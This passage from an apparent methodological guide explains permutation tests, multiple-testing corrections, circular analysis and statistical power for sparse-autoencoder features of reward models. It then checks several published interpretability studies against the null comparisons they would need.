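If the null is true, the real data are just one more draw, so the real statistic is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. It comes first with probability 1/(B + 1), which is the p-value when b is zero. The added 1 counts the real data as one of the draws. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this formula to compare a language model with its random copies. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 for 20 draws and 0.0099 for 100. The test is valid for any number of draws, but with few draws it can't distinguish a strong result from a very strong one.

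Many analysts use b/B instead. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this makes false alarms too common. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, the false alarm rate is 2/21, or 9.5 per cent. The error is worse when there are many tests. In the paper's example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect. No correction for multiple tests can remove them, because zero multiplied by any number is zero. Similarly, with 1,000 draws for each of 16,384 features, about 16 would get a p-value of zero even if no feature had any effect.

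The choice of allowed shuffles also affects whether the p-value is valid. Hemerik and Goeman (2017), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, proved that the formula is valid when the shuffles form a group, which means that every shuffle can be undone by an allowed shuffle and that any two in succession make another allowed shuffle. Independent coin flips for each pair satisfy this condition, but "balanced" flips, which reverse exactly half the pairs, do not. Suppose a feature favours the chosen response in all four of the pairs where it differs. Coin flips would produce this result one time in 16. But reversing exactly two of the four pairs always gives a tie, so the real result would exceed all 100 balanced draws, giving a p-value of 0.0099.

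### The price of searching 16,384 features

At a threshold of 0.05, about 820 of 16,384 irrelevant features will pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5 per cent. The threshold becomes 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. A p-value can't be that small unless B is at least about 330,000.

This many draws is feasible for shuffled labels, because each draw only requires adding up saved activations again. The same number would take about 230 days for shuffled-preference heads at a minute each, and 450 years for frozen dictionaries at 12 hours each.

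It takes far less computation to record only the highest value among all 16,384 features in each draw, as in the first coin-flip example. A feature's corrected p-value then comes from the usual formula, with b as the number of maxima that reach the feature's real value. As Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) explains, a false discovery occurs somewhere in the dictionary exactly when the largest null value passes the threshold, so controlling the maximum controls the chance of any false discovery. Nineteen draws are enough to reach a corrected p-value of 0.05, and 99 are enough to reach 0.01.

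The maximum also adjusts for near-copies in the dictionary. If the features came in groups of ten near-copies, the threshold would fall from 4.66 to about 4.17 standard deviations, while Bonferroni would still correct for all 16,384 features.

The statistic has to be on the same scale for every feature, as Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, stress for brain images. If one feature has activations near 20 and the rest near 1, its raw preference contrast will set the maximum in almost every draw, and no other feature can pass. A better choice uses n₊, the number of pairs in which the feature is more active on the chosen response, and n₋, the number in which it is more active on the rejected one:

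z = (n₊ − n₋) / √(n₊ + n₋)

With coin-flip labels, z has a standard deviation of 1 for every feature. The feature that favours the chosen response in 1,080 of 2,000 pairs has a z of 3.6, which is below the 4.66 that the best of 16,384 features has to reach.

### Accepting a known share of false discoveries

An analyst who wants a list of candidates may tolerate a few mistakes. The false discovery rate is the expected share of a list that is false. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which

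p_(i) ≤ q i / m

It then reports the first i features. If q is 0.10 and 50 features pass, about five or fewer should be false on average. The 50th feature needs a p-value of at most 0.0003, so about 3,300 draws are enough. Pooling the null values of all features would require fewer draws, but it assumes that every feature has the same null distribution. Winkler and colleagues call the equivalent assumption for brain images untenable, and it is also unlikely to hold for features with very different firing counts.

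| Correction | What it limits | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | False alarms for one feature named in advance | 19 |
| Bonferroni | The chance of any false discovery | About 330,000 |
| Largest value in each draw | The chance of any false discovery | 19, or about 100 for a finer p-value |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, q = 0.10, 50 discoveries | The expected share of false discoveries | About 3,300 |

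The procedure's guarantee holds for independent features and some kinds of positive correlation, but it applies only on average across datasets. Suppose a dictionary has 50 features with strong real effects and 200 near-copies of one irrelevant feature. In most datasets none of the copies pass, but in about one in 650 they all do, and 80 per cent of the features that pass are false positives.

Larger dictionaries often split one concept across several features. If one concept that people really prefer is spread over 90 features and all of them pass, the procedure will admit about ten false features too. The list is then 90 per cent correct by feature, but it contains one real concept and about ten false ones. Splitting can also hide an effect. A feature that favours the chosen response in 112 of 160 pairs has a z of 5.1 and passes. If the SAE splits it into four features that each favour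 the chosen response in 28 of 40 pairs, each has a z of 2.5 and none passes.

Analysts can reduce both problems by grouping similar features and testing each group. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* proposes another solution, called knockoffs, which gives each feature a synthetic copy and selects the features that clearly beat their copies. Each copy has the same correlations with the other features as the original but no link of its own to the label. Because the method tests whether a feature adds information beyond all the others, it may select neither of two near-identical features even if the concept they share is real.

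### Voodoo correlations

Corrections for multiple tests help decide whether an effect exists, but they don't make its measured size accurate. Neuroscientists argued over this distinction in 2009. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (first titled "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience"), Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) pointed out that studies were reporting correlations as high as 0.96 between personality and brain activity. Both measurements are noisy, so with typical reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, even a perfect underlying correlation should measure only about √(0.8 × 0.7), which they gave as 0.74.

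Vul and colleagues surveyed the researchers behind 55 articles, and 53 replied. In 28 cases, the researchers had searched the brain for places where activity correlated with personality, then used the same data to report the correlation at those places. To show the effect of this method, Vul and colleagues compared ten days of temperatures on an Alaskan island with the prices of 3,315 shares. The shares that correlated most strongly with the temperatures had an average correlation of −0.87.

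In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), Lieberman, Berkman and Wager objected that a properly corrected search of the whole brain validly tests, in one step, where a correlation exists, and that the correlations shown afterwards only describe the places found. In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009), Vul and colleagues agreed that a corrected search can establish that a correlation exists. But they quoted researchers who had treated the inflated values as real effect sizes, including one comparison of "74% vs. 16%" of variance explained. In the one reanalysis they knew of, using separate data for selection and measurement reduced a correlation from about 0.81 to 0.56, which halved the variance explained.

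This error is called circular analysis, or double dipping. It can also make an effect appear where there is none. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, chose brain locations using all their data, then trained a classifier on half the data and tested it on the other half. It appeared to identify both the type of object people were looking at and the task they were doing more than 90 per cent of the time, and it did equally well on random numbers. When they chose the locations without the test data, accuracy on random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75 per cent for the type of object, which was still significant. They found at least one circular analysis in 42 per cent of 134 brain imaging papers from 2008, but did not think all of those papers' main claims were wrong.

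The same error is easy to reproduce with reward model features. Suppose an analyst generates random numbers for each pair's score difference and its activation differences on 16,384 features. The analyst picks the ten features most strongly correlated with the score difference, reverses the sign of any with a negative correlation, adds the ten together and correlates the total with the score difference. The table gives the calculated values of the correlations to expect, with standard deviations where the average is zero.

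| How the analyst measures the correlation | 100 pairs | 2,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| On the pairs used to pick the features | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| On the same number of new pairs | 0 ± 0.10 | 0 ± 0.02 |
| Shuffled scores, keeping the same ten features | 0 ± 0.10 | 0 ± 0.02 |
| Shuffled scores, picking ten new features each time | 0.77 | 0.25 |

The third row shows the mistake that step 2 prevents. If the null draws reuse the features the analyst has already picked, 0.77 is more than seven standard deviations from zero and exceeds every draw, but it is an ordinary result when each draw repeats the search.

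The analyst can safely select features by n₊ + n₋, the number of pairs in which the feature differs. Swapping the labels within a pair never changes this number, so the selection can't favour the real labels. Features that differ in fewer than 20 pairs can't pass the Bonferroni threshold even if all those pairs favour the chosen response, so the analyst can drop them before the test and correct for fewer features.

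Grouping can be circular as well. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of neurons that show no average change after a treatment. If researchers group the neurons by their activity before the treatment, the quiet ones seem to become more active and the active ones less active, because extreme measurements are often partly due to chance. An analyst who groups features by their preference contrast before reward training and then measures how each group changed should expect the same pattern even if training had no effect.

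### Power, prompts and seeds

Power is the chance that a test detects a real effect of a given size. Suppose a feature favours the chosen response in a share s of the pairs where it differs. The number of such pairs needed for 80 per cent power is about

n = ( (t + 0.84) / (2s − 1) )²

where t is the threshold in standard deviations, 1.96 for a feature named in advance and 4.66 for the best of 16,384.

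| Share favouring the chosen response | Pairs needed, named in advance | Pairs needed, found by search |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 1,200 | 4,700 |
| 60% | 200 | 760 |
| 75% | 30 | 120 |

Each feature is active on only 16 responses on average, so a failed test is almost uninformative for most features in the dictionary. Even the feature that favours the chosen response in 54 per cent of all 2,000 pairs would pass the search only about one time in seven.

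These figures assume that the pairs are independent, which they may not be if several share a prompt. Suppose the 2,000 pairs come from 500 prompts with four pairs each, and results within a prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the count is then 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times as large, so the pairs carry about as much information as 1,050 independent ones. The z falls from 3.6 to 2.6, and the two-sided p-value rises from 0.0003 to 0.009. To allow for this, the analyst can flip all the pairs from a prompt together, which Winkler and colleagues call whole-block exchangeability. The number of prompts then limits the number of possible flips, and eight prompts allow only 2⁸ = 256. If the analyst holds out data, all the pairs from a prompt should go in the same split.

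Shuffling labels for one SAE doesn't measure how much the result depends on that SAE's random seed, so the analyst should also report the effect for each retrained SAE. The SAEs' p-values come from the same pairs, so they are not independent evidence, but twice their median is a valid combined p-value. If the null is true, on average at most 2.5 per cent of the SAEs will have a p-value of 0.025 or less, so half or more of them can reach that level in at most 5 per cent of datasets.

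### A worked verdict

An analyst suspects that the reward model in the running example rewards worked examples. The analyst splits the 2,000 pairs, one per prompt, in half and decides in advance that an advantage over length of less than 2 percentage points is not worth reporting. On the first 1,000 pairs, the search picks a feature that a language model describes as "worked examples". The feature differs between the two responses in 400 pairs and favours the chosen response in 256 of them, or 64 per cent. Its z of 5.6 is higher than the largest value in any of 999 label shuffles.

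On the other 1,000 pairs, the feature again differs in 400 pairs and favours the chosen response in 240, or 60 per cent. The drop from 64 per cent is typical for the top feature from a search. Only one feature remains to be tested, so the held-out p-values need no correction for 16,384 tests.

| Null | Real result | Null draws | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip labels | 240 of 400 pairs | Average 200; 0 of 999 reach 240 | 0.001 |
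| Random labels that keep the link between length and choice | 240 of 400 pairs | Average 212; 2 of 999 reach 240 | 0.003 |
| Ablation of 99 other features with similar firing rates and activation sizes | Score falls by 0.12 | Average fall 0.09; 30 of 99 reach 0.12 | 0.31 |

For the length null, people chose the longer response in 60 per cent of the pairs, and the feature was more active on the longer response in 260 of the 400. Length alone therefore predicts 260 × 0.6 + 140 × 0.4 = 212 pairs. The effect over this null is 28 pairs, or 7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2.2 to 11.8. The lower end of that interval is just above the 2-point minimum.

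The feature fails the third null. Removing it lowers the score, but removing a comparable feature often lowers it just as much. The test was not very sensitive, because reaching a p-value of 0.05 required a fall of more than 0.25, the fifth-largest among the controls. The data therefore don't rule out a modest effect specific to this feature.

The original claim required the feature to pass all three nulls. That rule needs no multiple-testing correction, because an extra requirement can only make a false claim harder to establish. An analyst who planned to report whichever null the feature passed would need one.

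The analyst can still make a narrower claim: "In these pairs, people chose the response on which this feature was more active 60 per cent of the time, 7 points more than length predicts. We found no evidence that the reward model's score depends on it more than on similar features." This claim omits the phrase "worked examples" because none of the three nulls tested that description of the feature. It also applies only to this dictionary until the analyst repeats the search with other SAEs.

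More preference pairs would not establish the causal claim. Guo and colleagues prove that associations in natural text generally can't determine what an intervention will do. Two models can give identical scores to every response in a dataset and still react in opposite ways to an edit that moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary across those responses. In their language-model experiments, which compared at most 11 prompts at a time, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the activations varied.

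### Are significance tests the wrong tool?

Some researchers would object that most work on reward model features is exploratory, meant to suggest ideas, and that demanding a p-value for each idea would discard good ones along with bad ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this and exempts exploratory work from its recommendations. The exemption is reasonable as long as the output stays a list of candidates. Once someone cites a feature on that list as evidence that a reward model "rewards flattery", they are making a claim, which the analyst should test on new pairs.

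A second complaint is that significance tests address an uninteresting question. Vul and colleagues argued that a list of brain areas with nonzero correlations teaches researchers little without the strength of those correlations, and the same is true of a list of features. But an effect size also needs a null. The correlation of 0.77 in the simulation would look impressive to anyone who didn't know that random numbers produce the same value. Reporting how far the effect exceeds the null addresses both concerns.

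The most serious objection is that no null is exactly true, so enough data will make anything significant. Vul and colleagues suspected that correlations between brain and behaviour are rarely exactly zero, and the same is probably true of the effects of reward model features. With 2 million pairs, a feature that favoured the chosen response 50.2 per cent of the time would have a z of 5.7 and remain significant after correction for testing every feature in the dictionary. The remedy is to set a minimum effect in advance, as in the worked example, and require the whole confidence interval to exceed it.

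The objection applies less to nulls that replace the dictionary or the head. More text makes each measurement more precise but does not remove the differences between random dictionaries. If 30 per cent of them explain the score as well as the trained one, the p-value will settle near 0.30 no matter how many responses the analyst collects.

A small p-value can also be uninformative because the null was too easy to beat. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) describes this as another form of circular reasoning, in which researchers test a new idea against a benchmark that leaves out known facts and then present those facts as a discovery. Rubinov estimates that the problem has affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks in a decade. For reward models, one such known fact is that length affects human choices.

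## Apply the checks to published studies of reward model features

Most published studies of reward model features include at least one of these comparisons, sometimes only in an appendix, but few include the one needed to support their main claim.

### Edited prompts that moved the reward

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, by Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann, makes the most direct causal claim. It names features that raise or lower the score of a reward model built on GPT-J. Riggs and Brinkmann trained SAEs with 32,000 features at each of six layers. They selected the 2,000 preference pairs, out of about 155,000, with the largest differences in score. They used attribution patching to shortlist 300 features, then ablated each one individually. Their attribution score is the ablation effect, which suits a causal claim.

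They then wrote new prompts to test their findings. One feature responded to "I don't know", and removing it had raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. On a new prompt, "I don't know" scored −7.19, below both a joke and the statement that Paris is the capital of France. Invented web addresses also scored worse than an unrelated fact about Paris. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score. Conceding that the user was right also raised the score on four different questions.

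These edits are the best evidence in the study. The new texts were not used to choose the features, and the score moved in the predicted direction. The result also doesn't depend on the SAE, since anyone can add the phrase and rescore the text.

The edits don't establish whether the named features cause the effect. Removing them usually closed only part of the gap. Even without the five most influential web address features, the invented addresses still scored too low. Removing four features for "Thank you. No problem!" returned the score to that of the plain answer in only two versions of the text. The study didn't test removing four other features that are equally active on the same responses. If that lowered the score just as much, the phrase would still raise the reward, but the feature labels would no longer explain why.

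Riggs and Brinkmann also report that ablating the feature didn't change the scores of responses without the pattern. Ablation can't change a score where the feature is inactive, so this result shows only that the feature fires selectively.

The study reports that a second feature for repeated text had a cosine of 0.14 with the first, and calls this significant in about 4,000 dimensions. The value exceeds 0.067, the largest cosine expected among 32,000 isotropic directions. However, covariance draws would be a fairer comparison, and four other features were even closer to the first.

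In the comments under the post, a reader asked whether the method does better than plain inspection, where people look at scored responses, guess a pattern and edit a response to check it. The reader said AI companies already do this and find strong spurious patterns, such as a preference for long answers. Riggs replied that features isolate an effect better, because someone who shortens a response may also remove its final punctuation without noticing. This is reasonable, but the post doesn't test it. To test it fairly, researchers could give two groups of people the same scored pairs, show the features to only one group, and count how many working edits each group finds. If the groups did equally well, the SAE would add little to what people can see in the text.

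Another reader counted strings such as "https://" in the human preference data. The counts largely explained the model's scoring tendencies, although many individual pairs showed the opposite pattern. This reader also suggested that the edited prompts might show how the model handles unusual text rather than how it scores ordinary responses. Riggs agreed that this was likely for the "Thank you" case.

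When asked about failures, Riggs said that features for film titles and famous people had not led to working prompts. Reporting such failures is good practice, but readers also need to know how many features the researchers tried. Ten successes in 12 attempts would be much stronger evidence than ten in 100.

### Contrast scores and cleaner preference data

Shi and colleagues ranked 16,384 features by preference contrast on safety datasets, then asked GPT-4o to rate from 1 to 5 how closely features related to safety. The ratings seem reliable, since on 500 random features GPT-4o agreed exactly with human raters more than 80 per cent of the time and never differed by more than two points. The 100 features with the largest contrast scores mostly received ratings near 5, while ratings for 100 random features from the same dictionary were much more spread out.

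The contrast score therefore finds safety-related features. But in these datasets people mostly chose the safer response, so almost anything that separates the two responses will concern safety. A list of the words that differ most between chosen and rejected responses might get similar ratings. The test also can't support the paper's statement that the reward model preferred one response "due to a strong activation" on the top feature, because preference contrast doesn't involve the reward head.

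The description of that top feature is also puzzling. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but its contrast score is positive (0.59), so it was more active on the responses people chose. It may respond to refusals that mention such material. A rating for safety relevance would not reveal such a mistake, because harmful content and refusals both count as relevant.

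A more practical test used the features to find noisy preference pairs. Shi and colleagues kept 32 features with the highest safety rating and scored each pair by how well these features agreed with the human choice. They removed the lowest-scoring 2 to 10 per cent of pairs and trained new reward models on the rest. The table gives the smaller model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, averaged over the five amounts removed.

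| How they chose the pairs to remove | Average safety accuracy |
|---|---|
| No removal | 92.3 |
| At random | 92.3 |
| By the reward model's own scores | 92.6 |
| By GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the pairs | 92.2 |
| By SAE features, main settings | 93.5 |
| By SAE features, 11 other settings | 92.9 |

The comparison with GPT-4o-mini, which appears only in an appendix, is a useful text-only baseline, and the features did better than it. They also did better than random removal at all five amounts, in both this model and a larger one. But the gain is small: this part of RewardBench has 740 pairs, so 1.2 points is about nine pairs, and single runs with random removal ranged from 91.2 to 93.0. Two of the 11 other settings did slightly better than the main one, and one did worse than random removal, so a typical gain is closer to half a point. In a related test, reversing the labels of pairs chosen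 by the features lowered safety accuracy more than reversing the labels of random pairs.

Removing random pairs tests whether the choice of pairs matters, but not whether the features used to choose them matter. To test the features, Shi and colleagues could run the same search on a frozen dictionary and rank the pairs with its best 32 features. If this worked equally well, the gain would come from the human labels that guide the search, and the learned features would be unnecessary.

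Another appendix tests a causal claim by multiplying one safety feature's activation by five. This raised the scores of 20 chosen safety responses by 1.04 on average, and those of 20 chosen chat responses by only 0.02. The effect on chat is small mainly because the feature was nearly inactive there. The effect on safety responses is hard to judge without doing the same to other features that are active on them. Multiplying by five adds four times the feature's normal activation, so if the score changed linearly with activation, the feature would normally contribute only about 0.26.

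### Reward models built from features

Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim for their model, SARM, because its score is by design a weighted sum of feature activations. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of Llama, froze its encoder and put a linear head on top. They then trained the head and the layers below the encoder on about 77,000 preference pairs. Their largest model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, and outscored every other model in their comparison, including GPT-4.1 at 72.3.

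To test whether the learned encoder makes SARM more accurate, they also replaced it with a randomly initialized linear layer of the same size. The score fell by 5.2 points, to 68.4. Training the SAE on every token, instead of only the last token of each sentence, gave a score of 71.5. These are single runs, but changing the dictionary size in a smaller SARM moved the score by only about 1.3 points, so the 5.2-point drop is unlikely to be noise.

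Whether this counts as a frozen-dictionary test depends on details that the paper doesn't give. It doesn't state whether the random layer stayed frozen or kept the TopK step. Without TopK, a random matrix W followed by a linear head w gives

w·(W x) = (Wᵀ w)·x

which is just an ordinary reward head on the activation x. The 68.4 would then be the score of a normal reward model with half its layers removed, rather than that of a random dictionary. A random encoder that kept TopK could do better or worse.

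Even 68.4 is higher than the scores of two of the six public reward models built on Llama 8B that Zhang and colleagues list. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a model's features mean anything. Training the lower layers adds to this concern, because they can learn to pass preference information through whatever features the encoder has.

The claim that SARM is interpretable needs a different comparison. GPT-4o labeled SARM's features from the texts that activate them, with labels such as "Harmful actions and advice". The ten examples chosen for the paper all have weights with the expected sign, such as positive for ethical considerations and negative for instructions to commit crimes, but the paper gives no rate of agreement for the whole dictionary. The researchers could label the features of a frozen random encoder after the same reward training. If its most heavily weighted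 features had equally sensible labels and signs, the ten examples would be weak evidence that the learned dictionary makes SARM interpretable.

A head trained on random preference labels would also help, because the weights are small. Three passes through the data in batches of 512 pairs take about 450 steps, and at SARM's learning rate, AdamW could move a weight by at most about 0.0018 in that time. The ten weights range in size from 0.00035 to 0.00089. The paper doesn't give their starting values, but if those were random numbers of similar size, some of the signs could be left over from the start. All of SARM's reward training took 40 hours on an A100, so a few runs with random labels would be feasible.

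Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of one safety feature. Scores rose for chosen responses to safety prompts and barely changed for other responses. Multiplying weight w_i by a constant c changes a score by exactly

(c − 1) w_i f_i

so the effect was certain to appear wherever the feature was active and nowhere else. As with Nadaf's steering at the final layer, the intervention adds little to the formula. The experiment does show where the feature fires. Zhang and colleagues picked it on one benchmark, and it still separated safe responses from others on another. A count of refusal phrases might do the same.

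*SparseRM* takes its features from an ordinary language model and trains only a small reward head. For each SAE feature, it compares how often the feature is active on chosen and on rejected responses. It keeps the 128 features that most favour chosen responses and the 128 that most favour rejected ones. It then takes the dot product of the model's activation with each of the 256 feature directions and feeds the results to the head. The table shows the head's accuracy with these inputs and with three alternatives, using Gemma-2-9B on three datasets.

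| Input to the reward head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Selected SAE directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| SAE feature activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

Random directions keep 93 to 97 per cent of the accuracy above chance. A high figure is expected because a few hundred random directions roughly preserve the distances between activations, so chosen and rejected responses that are far apart in the full space usually stay apart in the smaller one. The selected directions were better by 1.4 to 2.9 points across the three datasets, so selection probably helps, but only slightly.

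The paper doesn't define "random" here. If the directions came from the same SAE, the result shows that the method's choice of features matters little. If they were arbitrary vectors, it shows that the SAE matters little.

*SparseRM* looked up descriptions of its ten top features for TruthfulQA and counted four as related to judging whether statements are correct, but it doesn't report how many of ten random features would qualify. The descriptions also concern the texts on which a feature is active, while the reward head receives dot products, which are usually nonzero even when the feature is inactive. When the head received the feature activations instead, it did about as well as with random directions.

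Its other claim is that SAE directions generalize better. Language models trained further on their own answers, filtered by a reward model, scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher when the reward model used the selected directions than when it used the whole activation. But the whole activation has 3,584 entries, 14 times as many as the selected set, and each dataset had only about 1,000 training pairs. Having fewer inputs could explain the advantage. Repeating the experiment with 256 random directions would test that.

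The text alone may also be a strong predictor. The prompts that generate red-teaming answers include four demonstrations, three of which have a "correct" answer that is clearly longer than the "incorrect" one. A word-count classifier like the one in the study of reward-informed SAEs would show how much of the accuracy comes from such differences.

### Tuned language models and preference datasets

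Some researchers look for learned preferences outside the reward model. In early experiments, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make Pythia-70m, a very small language model, write positive film reviews. They trained SAEs on the original and tuned models and asked GPT-4 to describe 50 features from each. The descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films for 21 features in the tuned model and 13 in the original.

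The comparison with the original model is a valuable check that most later studies left out. It also weakens the result, because the difference between 21 and 13 has a p-value of about 0.14. Marks and colleagues doubted that 13 of the original model's 50 features were about film opinions. All the example texts were film reviews, so GPT-4 may have mistaken a general feature for one about films. Marks and colleagues also trained two dictionaries of different sizes for each model and kept the features that matched best, which reduces the risk of reporting something that appeared by chance in one SAE.

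Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, trained probes to recover the reward from SAE reconstructions of a tuned model's activations. In one task, the reward came from a list of words with human sentiment ratings. The rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the ratings was 0.093 for Pythia-160m, with a p-value of 0.014, and was not significant for two other models. Their baseline, a regression with random weights, gave −0.037. This baseline is easy to beat because it was not fitted to the ratings. Comparing against probes trained on the model before tuning would be a better test, because a language model already represents "great" as positive before any reward training.

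The same gap affects the most striking results, in which probes for two other tasks separated positive from negative versions of a text with at least 99.8 per cent accuracy. Another language model had rewritten the texts to differ in qualities such as toxicity, so a classifier using only the words might separate them nearly as well. If probes on the original model were equally accurate, the result would be no evidence of what the model learned from feedback.

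Marks and colleagues also removed the features that GPT-4 had linked to the task. The average reward for completions fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. They didn't remove an equal number of other features for comparison. The linked features were active on 14 to 20 per cent of the inputs with strongly positive predictions, compared with 4 to 9 per cent for the average feature. However, the average includes rare features, so the linked ones may just be more common in film reviews.

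Movva and colleagues avoid several of these problems by making a narrower claim. They describe what people prefer in seven datasets, and state that the features need not cause those preferences. Because the claim isn't about a reward model, they don't need a random head or untrained model as a baseline. They also used only 32 features per dataset, so far fewer features could look good by chance than in a dictionary of 16,384. They kept a feature's description only if it predicted the feature's activity on new pairs, after a Bonferroni correction.

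In one dataset, people explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60.4 per cent of these explanations matched at least one of the four features active on the pair, compared with 33.3 per cent for four random inactive features. The difference is convincing, but the baseline may be slightly too low, because common features are more likely to be active and may also match more explanations. Giving each pair the four active features from another pair would preserve how often each feature appears while breaking its link to the explanation.

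Movva and colleagues also used a feature to correct data from LMArena, a public site where people vote between chatbots. Voters often chose harmful answers over refusals, so the researchers reversed the labels of 1,000 such pairs and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, where chance is 25. Reversing random labels would mostly move accuracy towards chance, not well past it, so the feature had picked out relevant pairs.

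*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* studied the preferences of language models that act as judges, and compared SAEs with other ways of extracting concepts. It found that SAEs gave substantially more interpretable features and predicted the judges' choices about as well. Competing methods are a harder test than random directions because they also learn from the data.

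### Studies against nulls

For each study, the table lists the comparisons relevant to its features and the comparison that would add the most. The main gap is in the column for random heads and labels, since none of the four studies that explain or build reward models tested its features against a random head or shuffled preferences.

| Study | Random or alternative features | Random head or labels | Text-only predictor | Untrained or original model | Control for interventions | Most useful addition |
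|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riggs and Brinkmann | None | None | Raised in comments, not run | None | Responses without the pattern | Ablate other features that are equally active |
| Shi and colleagues | Random features, for safety ratings | None | GPT-4o-mini, for removing pairs | None | Random pairs for removal, none for steering | Choose pairs with a frozen dictionary |
| Zhang and colleagues | Random encoder, for accuracy | None | None | None | Responses outside the target group | Describe the features of a frozen random encoder |
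| *SparseRM* | Random directions, for accuracy | None | None | None | No intervention on features | Use random directions to filter training data |
| Marks and colleagues | Dictionaries of two sizes | Untrained regression | None | Original model, in early work only | None | Train the same probes on the original model |
| Movva and colleagues | Random inactive features | Significance tests on human choices | Length | Not needed for the claim | No causal claim about features | Swap active features between pairs |
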